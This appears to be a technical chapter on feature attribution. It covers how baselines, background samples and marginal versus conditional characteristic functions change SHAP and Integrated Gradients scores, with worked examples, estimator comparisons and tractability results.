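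The best baseline for Integrated Gradients may be the worst for a method that follows a different path from the baseline to the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs, using a quality score on which higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The order was reversed for the paper's own method, which follows a different path and scored 0.345 with the all-zero baseline and 0.314 with the blurred copy.

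### Averaging over background data

If no single reference stands out, a developer can use many. The marginal characteristic function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ]

where X′ is a random row of background data, often a sample of the training set. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, call the combined input a hybrid, because some of its values come from x and the rest from another row. The scores now explain how far the prediction for x lies from the average prediction over the background.

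The marginal scores are the average of the baseline scores against each row. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, build their account of Shapley explanations on this decomposition. One of their examples is a removal company whose model recommends only men who are good at lifting. The applicant is a man who lifts well, so the model outputs 1. The background contains three kinds of people:

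| Background applicant | Share | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| not male, poor lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| male, poor lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| male, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model treats its two requirements identically, yet lifting scores nine times as much as being male. This is because 90% of the background applicants are men, so this applicant rarely differs in sex from the person he is compared with. An auditor who took the score of 0.05 as a sign that sex hardly matters would be badly wrong, since the model rejects every woman. Sundararajan and Najmi show that dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity still hold after averaging over the background, but symmetry holds only if the background distribution is also symmetric in the two features.

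Looking at the rows separately would reveal the problem, because being male gets a score of 0.5 in the first row. Merrick and Taly also use the row-by-row scores to calculate confidence intervals, which show how far off an average from a limited sample might be.

For a linear model, the baseline score of feature i against row r is βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient. Averaging over the rows gives βᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of feature i), which is the formula that gave the loan applicant's scores of 80, −20 and −25.

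Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, objects that this result can give features with equal coefficients different scores. For f = x₁ + x₂, where both features have a mean of 1/2, the scores are x₁ − 1/2 and x₂ − 1/2. But a local score is supposed to reflect the feature's value as well as its coefficient. The two features in Lu's example are also always equal, so their scores differ only for inputs that never occur.

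### Drawing missing features together or separately

When two or more features are missing, the developer can take all their values from the same background row or draw each from a different row. Using the same row, called joint sampling, preserves the relationships among the missing features. Datta and colleagues used different rows, which destroys those relationships. Neither method accounts for how the missing features relate to the known ones.

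Sundararajan and Najmi show with a small example that the two are not equivalent. Let f = x₁ × x₂, let the input be (1, 1), and suppose the background contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers.

| Known features | Joint sampling | Separate sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Joint sampling produces (1, 1) half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Separate sampling produces it only a quarter of the time, because half of its draws are (0, 1) or (1, 0), so the average output is 0.25. The sampling method therefore changes the total to be divided between the features, which is 0.5 under joint sampling and 0.75 under separate sampling. Each feature scores 0.25 in the first case and 0.375 in the second.

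The choice can also affect whether a feature appears to matter. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives the example f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features have a mean of zero, a variance of one and a correlation of 0.3. For the input (1, −0.7), sampling the missing features jointly gives the first feature a score of 0, because its own effect (0.4) and its half of the interaction (−0.4) cancel. Sampling them separately removes the correlation, and the score becomes 0.3.

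In a linear model such as the lender's, the two procedures give the same result, because the average of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related.

### Choosing the comparison group

The background data need not represent everyone. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference group deliberately, to suit the question that the explanation is meant to answer. Here is the same loan applicant, with a score of 510, compared with three groups:

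| Comparison group | Mean income | Mean savings | Mean missed payments | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 475 |
| approved applicants | 55 | 30 | 0.2 | 570 |
| applicants with one missed payment | 35 | 10 | 1 | 410 |

The attributions are:

| Comparison group | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 80 | −20 | −25 | 35 |
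| approved applicants | 20 | −40 | −40 | −60 |
| applicants with one missed payment | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Income is the applicant's main advantage in the first and third comparisons. In the comparison with approved applicants, low savings and the missed payment outweigh it. All three rows are correct, so someone who wanted to justify or criticise the lender's decision could choose among them. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which group the lender's applicant was compared with.

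Narrow background groups suit some tasks. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background rows that resemble the anomaly, so that the explanation compares an unusual reading with others taken in similar circumstances. The drawback is that any feature value the anomaly shares with those rows scores close to zero, even if it contributed to the alarm.

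A random sample of rows is also a comparison group. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that each sample defines its own characteristic function. They explained the same predictions five times with different samples of 100 rows, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between pairs of runs. The dataset has only ten features and the procedure allowed for all 1,024 coalitions, so the background rows are probably the main source of the disagreement. On two much smaller datasets, the top-ranked feature kept its rank in about 96% to 97% of runs.

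Some users compress the background data into a few cluster centres, which makes the results more repeatable. But on the same credit data, Hwang and colleagues found that in 78% to 90% of the explanations built on cluster centres, the top three features differed substantially from those obtained with the full training data. So repeatability is weak evidence that a background sample represents the population the user had in mind.

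### Inputs that could not exist

The main defect of both constructions is that a hybrid input may describe something impossible. For example, filling in a person's years of employment from a different row can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. Such inputs are off-manifold, meaning they lie outside the region where real data occur. The model has never been trained on them, so its output may not be sensible.

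Malware detection is an extreme case. The detector's inputs are groups of measurements that depend on each other because they describe the same program file. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) argues that mixing groups from different files gives combinations that no real program would produce. An analyst who reads the scores may then be learning how the detector reacts to unrealistic inputs.

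Almost every coalition carries this risk because it may use hybrid inputs. The exceptions are the full coalition, which uses the real input, and, with joint sampling, the empty coalition, which uses real background rows. With separate sampling, even the empty coalition mixes values from different rows.

One consequence, which Hiabu and colleagues point out, is that two models can agree on every real input and still receive different scores. Return to the background that contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The three models below all output 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so no real case can tell them apart. The scores are for the input (1, 1), with joint sampling:

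| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a model that extrapolates badly | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The contrast between the first two rows is arguably informative, since one formula uses both features and the other uses only x₁. The third row is harder to defend because its negative score for x₂ comes entirely from an output of 3 for an input that never occurs. Researchers disagree about whether this justifies switching to the conditional average. Hiabu and colleagues also note that people can manipulate explanations that rely on such inputs.

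Hybrids cause problems when the features depend on each other and the model is flexible, which is common in the applications where people most want explanations. If the features are independent, hybrids are as plausible as real rows. If the model is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere, so evaluating it off the data manifold causes no problem.

### Recent attempts to find better baselines

*FRInGe* (2026) describes three responses to baseline dependence in Integrated Gradients: averaging over many baselines, constructing sets of them, and weighting some candidates more than others. Several papers from 2025 try to define what makes a baseline good.

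Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose three conditions for the baseline of a two-class classifier. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model gives both classes a probability of 1/2, and within the data distribution. It should also be the closest such point to the input, because a straight line from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times. Their algorithm finds boundary points by stepping towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class the model currently gives the lower probability, with smaller steps as the probability approaches 1/2.

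They tested the idea with Integrated Gradients on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. The nearest boundary point gave only positive scores, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. All-positive scores are easier to read, but they follow largely from the geometry, so their sign is not independent evidence that they are more accurate.

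Choosing the closest boundary point as the baseline also reintroduces a dependence on units. Suppose the lender approves scores of 480 or more, which puts the applicant 30 points above the boundary, and suppose the baseline need not stay within the data. Measuring distance in the formula's own units gives a nearest boundary point that differs from the applicant almost entirely in missed payments, which receive 99% of the 30 points. Measuring it in standard deviations, say 20 for income, 10 for savings and 0.5 for missed payments, gives income 86%. Affine scale invariance holds for a fixed baseline, but not for a rule that picks the baseline by distance.

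*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses several baselines and weights them separately for each picture. The default set has six: black, white, the picture's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise. A baseline gets more weight if its scores identify a small set of pixels whose removal sharply reduces the model's output. Across seven image classifiers, this improved on equal weighting by 19% to 36% on a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels, and by 6% to 19% on an overlap measure. The overlap result is more persuasive because the deletion test closely resembles the criterion that sets the weights. The method takes longer to run.

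For text, Lu argues that a replacement word should carry as little information as possible about the answer. Lu's example is the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classifies as negative. If "plot" and "confusing" are missing, one way of filling the gaps gives "practice is fun but brief", with a 51% probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" gives "plot is fun but brief", and the probability drops to 3%. Much of this drop comes from removing "practice", although "plot" appears to have made the review much more positive.

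Lu's remedy gives less weight to outputs in which the replacement word is itself a strong clue to the class. On five text datasets, the weighted scores did better than the unweighted ones on standard tests of whether the highest-ranked words drive the prediction. However, the weight applies only to the output without the feature, and it varies with the feature being examined. The method therefore no longer computes the Shapley values of a single v, and its scores need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The tests also use a baseline, since they replace removed words with padding, just as the pixel-deletion test must replace pixels with some neutral value.

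## Averaging over what the known features imply about the missing ones

The conditional characteristic function fills each gap only with values that fit the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The vertical bar means "given that", so v(S) is the average prediction among cases that share x's values for every feature in S. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP has this form. For someone who knows only x's values for the features in S, v(S) is also the guess at the model's output with the smallest expected squared error.

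Sundararajan and Najmi turn the definition into a procedure for a table of data. The procedure puts the features in some order and starts with the average prediction over all rows. It then deletes every row whose value for the first feature differs from x's, and averages again. The change in the average is the first feature's contribution. The procedure repeats this with the second feature on the shortened table, and so on to the last feature. Averaging each feature's contributions over all orderings gives its Shapley value.

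Take the lender's model that starts at 10 points and adds 4 for a permanent job, 2 for a degree and another 4 for having both. Leave out the landline, and suppose the data contain 100 applicants:

| Applicants | Permanent job | Degree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | 20 |
| 10 | yes | no | 14 |
| 10 | no | yes | 12 |
| 40 | no | no | 10 |

An applicant with a job and a degree scores 20, while the average score is 14.6. The 50 people with a job average 18.8, and the 40 of them who also have a degree average 20. If the job is added first, it contributes 4.2 and the degree 1.2. If the degree is added first, the average rises from 14.6 to 18.4 and then to 20, so the degree contributes 3.8 and the job 1.6. Averaging over the two orderings gives Shapley values of 2.9 for the job and 2.5 for the degree.

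The marginal characteristic function, with joint sampling, gives 3.2 and 2.2. The conditional scores are closer together because each feature carries information about the other. Half of all applicants have a job, but 80% of those with a degree do, so learning that an applicant has a degree raises the expected score partly by making a job more likely.

Every prediction in this procedure comes from a real row, so the model never processes an impossible combination of feature values. But the scores depend on relationships in the data as well as on the model.

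### Credit for features the model does not use

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, x and y, and the model f = y². The data contain three kinds of rows, and ε is a very small number:

| Share of rows | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The input to explain is the rare row (5, 5). Its output is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5, so there are about 22.5 points to divide. Every row with x = 5 also has y = 5, so knowing x is enough to determine the output, as is knowing y. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets all the points. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores about 11.25, even though the formula does not contain x.

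The conditional method also gave nonzero scores to the seven unused features in their diabetes model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in a fairness audit, a sensitive feature may get a large score even if the developer kept it out of the model, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model responds to it.

How much credit can an unused feature get? A linear model with two features gives a simple answer. Let f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and suppose that knowing x₁ makes the expected value of x₂ equal to ρx₁, and vice versa. This holds, for example, if the features follow a joint normal distribution. The four coalition values then give

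φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

φ₂ = b₂x₂ − (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The first term in each line is the marginal score. The second is a transfer between the features, which is zero when ρ = 0. If the model does not use x₂, then b₂ = 0, but x₂ still gets a score of ρb₁x₂/2.

The unused feature can receive most of the total attribution. With b₁ = 10, ρ = 0.8 and the input (1, 2), the prediction is 10. If we know only that x₂ = 2, we expect x₁ to be about 1.6 and the prediction to be about 16. The Shapley values are then 8 for x₂, which the model does not use, and 2 for x₁, which determines the output.

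Raising a feature's value can lower its score, even if the model's output never falls when that feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with f = 100x + y and three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score for y is about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) but about −7.9 for (1, 1), because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which adds 100 to the output, while y = 1 leaves x uncertain. A reader who saw both explanations might think that the model penalises high values of y.

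These effects come from dependence between the features, and when the features are independent, unused features score zero again. Sundararajan and Najmi also show that a suitable artificial distribution brings the conditional scores arbitrarily close to the baseline scores. One such distribution draws each feature independently, almost always at its baseline value and very rarely at the explained input's value. Conditioning on a feature then sets it to the input's value, while the others almost certainly stay at the baseline. The scores therefore depend on the chosen distribution as well as on the conditional formula.

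### When no two rows match

The data themselves are the obvious distribution to use, but they give uninformative scores when features are continuous, because exact matches are rare. Few people, for example, have the same blood pressure to the last decimal place. If every value in x is unique in the table, fixing the first feature in any ordering leaves only the row for x. That feature gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction, and the later features get nothing. Each of the d features comes first in 1/d of the orderings, so all features get equal scores, regardless of how the model uses them.

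Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Body mass index, which has the largest coefficient in the model, would then get the same score as sex, which the model does not use. This would happen even if the features were independent in the wider population, because each value identifies its row when all the values in a finite table are unique.

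A natural remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried keeping all rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of x in every known feature. This made the scores less sensitive to noise, but the two settings gave different scores, and the researchers found no clear way to choose between them.

### The disputed failure of linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional scores are not linear in the model, which would mean that the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of their scores. Their example adds a second model, f₂ = x, to the first, f₁ = y², and explains the same row, (5, 5). They treat f₁ as a function of y alone and f₂ as a function of x alone, so y gets all 22.5 points in the first model and nothing in the second. The sum of the two models has an output of 30 and an average of about 3.5, and each feature gets half of the 26.5 difference.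 The score for y is therefore 13.25, while its scores in the separate models add up to 22.5.

The discrepancy arises because the list of players changes. If x and y are players in all three games, y scores 11.25 for f₁. For f₂, the output is 5 and the average is about 1, so y scores 2. The sum is 13.25, which equals the score for the combined model. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) lists linearity as a basic property of conditional scores. Linearity holds as long as the input, the data and the list of features stay the same.

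The example does show that dropping an unused feature from the explanation changes the other scores. This matters for ensembles of decision trees, whose trees often use different features. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data for an ensemble of two trees, each two levels deep. Such a tree can use at most three of the ten features, so explaining each tree with only the features it uses would account for the result. The failure could not occur if all ten features were players in the explanations of both trees and the ensemble.

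### Estimating the averages from data

Unless the data is a small table of categorical features, a developer has to estimate the conditional averages. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that Kernel SHAP's assumption of independent features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They kept the method's regression but replaced its estimates of v(S).

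In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) sort the available estimators into six classes. Four generate values for the missing features, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs. The other two use regression to predict the average output directly.

The simplest class ignores dependence and samples the missing values from random rows, which gives the marginal characteristic function.

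The empirical method of Aas and colleagues gives more weight to training rows that are closer to x in the known features, taking those features' variances and correlations into account. It keeps only the closest rows, enough to hold, say, 95% of the total weight. It then runs the model on each of these rows with the known features set to x's values, and v(S) is the weighted average of the outputs. If the weights fall off steeply with distance, only a few rows count and the estimate is noisy. If they hardly fall off, the method approaches the marginal one. The problem worsens as coalitions grow, because few rows resemble x in many features at once.

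Parametric methods assume a particular shape for the joint distribution. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the missing ones also have a normal distribution once the others are known, and its mean is

μ_rest + Σ_rest,S × (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ × (x_S − μ_S)

Here μ holds the features' averages, Σ_S,S holds the variances and covariances of the known features, and Σ_rest,S holds the covariances between missing and known features. The formula starts from the missing features' averages and adjusts them according to how unusual the known values are. All the averages and covariances come from the training data. The method then draws random values from this distribution. Olsen and colleagues used 250 draws for each coalition.

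Real features are often skewed, so Aas and colleagues also proposed a version based on a Gaussian copula, which models the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution. This version converts each value to its rank in the data, and the rank to the corresponding point on a normal curve. It then draws the missing values on that scale with the formula above and converts them back. Each feature keeps its observed distribution, but the method still assumes a simple form of dependence in which several extreme values rarely occur together.

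Generative methods learn the dependence between features without assuming a formula for it. One method fits a decision tree for each coalition to group the training rows by their known features, then draws the missing values from the group that x falls into. Another, VAEAC, trains a neural network to generate plausible values for randomly hidden features, so one network works for every coalition.

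The regression methods estimate v(S) without filling in the missing values. This works because v(S) is the least-squares prediction of the model's output from the features in S. For each coalition, the developer fits a regression with those features as inputs and the model's prediction f(x), not the real outcome, as the target. Any regression method can be used, from linear regression to a random forest, but d features require 2^d − 2 separate fits. The empty and full coalitions need none, since their values are the average prediction and f(x).

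One can also fit a single regression for all coalitions by training it on copies of each row with different features blanked out and markers showing which ones are missing. Including every coalition turns 1,000 rows of 8 features into 254,000 rows, and 1,000 rows of 16 features into about 65 million.

Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, avoid this growth by randomly masking features while training a neural network. The training set has three copies of the data. The first is complete and has f(x) as its target. The second is completely masked and has the average prediction as its target. In the third, each feature is masked with probability 1/2, and the target is again f(x). The first two copies train the network to match the known values of the full and empty coalitions, and the third trains it on the coalitions in between.

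Richman and Wüthrich tested the network on a model that predicts claims for about 678,000 French motor insurance policies. One feature is a bonus-malus level, which starts at 100 for new drivers and falls by 5 points for each year without an accident, to a minimum of 50. A 20-year-old therefore cannot have reached level 50. For one driver of that age, the marginal version gave the bonus-malus level a large score that depended on the model's predictions for such impossible drivers. They preferred the conditional scores for this reason.

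Given all the features, the network was almost exactly as accurate as the original model, with a loss of 23.847 against 23.849 on new data. Its estimates for coalitions of a single feature, such as the driver's age, also followed the observed claims well. Larger partial coalitions are harder to check because few policies match on several features.

### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues first compared the six classes on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true conditional scores. Each dataset had eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the correlation was weaker between features further apart. The models ranged from linear formulas to curves with interactions. The researchers trained each estimator on 1,000 rows, used it to explain 250 predictions, and measured the average absolute difference between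 its scores and the true ones.

As expected with normal data, the methods that assumed a normal distribution, or something close to it, were usually the most accurate. On data from a Burr distribution, which is skewed and has heavy tails, the method that assumed a Burr distribution came first, VAEAC was generally second, and the normal method did worse. Ignoring dependence worked well when there was none but was often the worst choice at high correlations. It was more competitive with only 100 training rows, probably because the other methods had too little data to learn the dependence.

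The estimators also differ in when they need computing time. In one experiment, the methods that fill in missing values ran the model up to 15.9 million times to explain 250 predictions. The normal method took about 9 seconds per explanation. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features, took about 100 seconds to fit its 254 regressions and then explained all 250 predictions in half a second.

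The true scores are unknown for real data, so the researchers instead averaged the squared difference between the prediction f(x) and the estimate of v(S) over all test inputs and all coalitions except the empty and full ones. In expectation, this average equals the estimator's squared error plus a constant that is the same for every estimator. It can therefore rank estimators on a dataset, but it cannot show how accurate the best one is. It also measures errors in v, which may partly cancel in the Shapley values, but the two measures gave similar rankings in the simulations.

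*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) repeats these tests with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a set of new rows, and predicts the target values for the new rows in one pass, with no further training. This makes it practical to run a deep neural network separately for each coalition S. The developer gives TabPFN the columns in S, with the explained model's predictions as the target.

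The table combines results from the two studies, which used the same datasets and explained the same models. Lower values are better, and the number of features is in brackets:

| Estimator | Abalone (8) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dependence | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Linear regression per coalition | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
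| Projection pursuit per coalition | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forest per coalition | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) per coalition | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN per coalition | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The features in the abalone data are mostly measurements of a shellfish's size and weight, and their average correlation is 0.89. Ignoring this dependence raises the error from about 1.1 to 9.1.

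TabPFN had the best result on the abalone and diabetes data, where the models being explained were smooth. On the abalone data it took 4 minutes, while VAEAC, the previous best, took nearly 12 hours. That difference in time somewhat overstates the practical gain, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and VAEAC on an ordinary processor, and projection pursuit had already come within half a percent of VAEAC in less than 4 minutes. On the diabetes data, plain linear regression came within 0.001 of TabPFN in 2 seconds.

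The models for the wine and adult data consist of decision trees, so their output changes in jumps, and tree-based estimators did best on both datasets. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse in such cases. That is fair for the adult data, and TabPFN took about 3 days there, compared with 35 for CatBoost. A faster TabPFN setting got the same 0.029 in 11 hours. But on the wine data, TabPFN's 0.129 is closer to the result of ignoring dependence than to the random forest's 0.071. The table shows the best of the three TabPFN versions for the wine data. The other two scored between 0.142 and 0.145, hardly better than ignoring dependence.

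The results support Olsen and colleagues' advice to choose a regression method that resembles the model being explained. Both studies computed every coalition, so neither went beyond 14 features. With many more features, fitting a regression for each coalition becomes impossible, and a developer needs to train a single network for all coalitions, sample the coalitions, or group the features.

### The distribution behind path-dependent TreeSHAP

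TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for decision trees, comes in two versions. One uses background data and computes marginal scores. The other, called path-dependent, instead uses the number of training rows that passed through each branch. To compute v(S), it starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch that x takes whenever a split uses a known feature. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows at that split.

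Sundararajan and Najmi asked Scott Lundberg, TreeSHAP's lead developer, what distribution the algorithm assumes. He replied that it was "the distribution generated by the tree". One can picture this as walking down the tree and choosing each branch with probability proportional to the number of training rows that took it.

The example of the 100 applicants shows where this differs from true conditioning. Suppose the lender's model is a tree that splits on the job first and then, in both branches, on the degree. If only the job is known, the algorithm follows the "job" branch, where 80% of the training rows have a degree, so v({job}) is 18.8, the correct conditional value. If only the degree is known, the algorithm weights the two branches of the job split equally because half of all applicants have a job, even though 80% of applicants with a degree have one. So v({degree}) is 16, the marginal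 value.

The same model could also be a tree that splits on the degree first. This tree gives every applicant the same score as before, but the explanation changes:

| Characteristic function | v({job}) | v({degree}) | Score of job | Score of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 18.8 | 18.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Marginal | 17 | 16 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Path-dependent, job first | 18.8 | 16 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
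| Path-dependent, degree first | 17 | 18.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The path-dependent scores do not lie between the conditional and marginal ones, and the order of the splits determines which feature ranks first. In effect, the algorithm uses a known feature to infer features lower in the tree but not those higher up. No single distribution of jobs and degrees can match this, because if having a job makes a degree more likely, having a degree also makes a job more likely.

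Aas and colleagues found in simulations that TreeSHAP can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent, even though it captures some of the dependence. Richman and Wüthrich approximated their insurance model with an ensemble of trees, and the ensemble's TreeSHAP scores looked more like the marginal scores than the conditional ones. That comparison is less direct because the TreeSHAP scores were computed for the ensemble and the other scores for the original model.

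### When exact scores are tractable

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact conditional scores for trees is #P-hard when the distribution is the training data themselves. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. Finding the rows that match one coalition is easy, but there are exponentially many coalitions, and no general shortcut is known for adding up their contributions. The researchers conclude that if #P-hard problems have no efficient solution, as most computer scientists assume, no modification of path-dependent TreeSHAP can compute these scores exactly in a reasonable time.

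If the features are independent, the difficulty depends on the model, because Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For features with two possible values, the proof fixes each feature at x's value with some probability and otherwise treats it as missing and draws it at random. The resulting average output combines the values of coalitions of every size. Repeating the calculation with d + 1 different probabilities gives enough equations to recover the total value for each coalition size, and the Shapley formula needs only these totals.

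When features are independent, exact scores are therefore tractable for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions. Even slight dependence between features can make the tractable cases hard. Under a naive Bayes distribution, where features are independent once one hidden or observed category is known, exact scores are hard to compute even for trivial classifiers and linear regression.

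Van den Broeck and colleagues credit Arenas and co-workers with an efficient algorithm for a family of logical circuits with independent yes-or-no features. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) covers tractable cases of this kind and cases where even approximating the scores is hard. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva extend the analysis to characteristic functions that measure something other than the average prediction, and again find some families of classifiers tractable.

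## Whether to ignore or respect the dependence between features

The marginal and conditional characteristic functions can disagree about even the simplest model. Suppose the output is just the first of two features, f = x₁. Both features follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The input to explain is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. Four characteristic functions give these coalition values and scores:

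| Characteristic function | v(∅) | v({x₁}) | v({x₂}) | v({x₁, x₂}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the baseline already has x₁ = 1, so there is nothing to explain. The marginal and conditional rows differ only in v({x₂}). Given that x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8, and so is the expected output. But setting x₂ to 1 inside the model has no effect on the output, which still averages 0. Researchers disagree about which of these two values v({x₂}) should take.

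The two functions can yield different Shapley values when features are dependent, but Sarpong and Commey's claim that they always do is slightly too strong. For f = x₁ + x₂ and the same input, both give each feature a score of 1, because the correlation adds as much to each feature's score as it subtracts. The size of any difference depends on the model and the input.

### Setting an input and observing a feature

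In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that v({x₂}) should be 0. They distinguish a real feature, such as an applicant's income, from the number entered into the model. The two are normally equal, but someone could enter any income without changing the applicant's savings.

The argument uses the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which marks the difference between setting a variable and observing it. Setting the inputs in S cuts their link to the real features. The other inputs still copy their real features, so they keep their usual joint distribution. The average output is therefore

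E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal characteristic function with joint sampling. It requires only the causal knowledge that a model's inputs cause its output. It doesn't show what would happen if the applicant's real income changed, which would require a causal graph.

Contrary to the usual view of SHAP, Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal average, which Lundberg and Lee had used only as an approximation, is the right definition. They also conclude that Aas and colleagues moved SHAP further from that definition by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

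Their experiments are weaker support than their argument. They compared both kinds of scores with a benchmark for linear models, in which a feature's true contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one test, they fitted linear models to randomly chosen features from 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor data. The marginal scores came closer to the benchmark, but for a linear model the benchmark is the marginal score. The simulations by Aas and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they treat any departure from the conditional scores as an error. In the running example, the two kinds of scores differ by 0.4 for each feature, which is an error in the conditional scores under the first benchmark and in the marginal scores under the second.

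### Running the model where data never occur

The main objection to the marginal function is that it runs the model on off-manifold inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem", and Aas and colleagues share the concern.

In the running example, x₂ is below −1 in only about 0.1% of real cases with x₁ = 1, but in 16% of the draws used for the marginal average. This doesn't matter when f = x₁, because the output doesn't depend on x₂. But suppose a second model also returns x₁, except that it adds 10 whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 2. The two models differ on fewer than one real case in 1,000, and both predict 1 for the input (1, 1). The second model's marginal scores are 1.78 and −0.79, whereas its conditional scores are 0.60 and 0.39, almost the same as those for f = x₁.

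If the correlation were exactly 1, the two features would always be equal, so the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ would agree on every real case. Their marginal scores would still differ, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the conditional function would give each feature 0.5 in both models. Frye and colleagues generalise this to any exact constraint on the features, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0. A developer can add multiples of the constraint to the formula, which changes the marginal scores but leaves the conditional scores and every real prediction the same.

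Marginal scores make it possible to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the average marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar.

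The zero attribution is correct if an auditor wants to know whether the network responds to the sex column, but misleading if the auditor wants to know whether the predictions still follow sex through other columns, such as marital status. The auditor also cannot tell from the 98.5% figure how much bias remains, because the predictions that changed could be the ones in which sex had mattered most.

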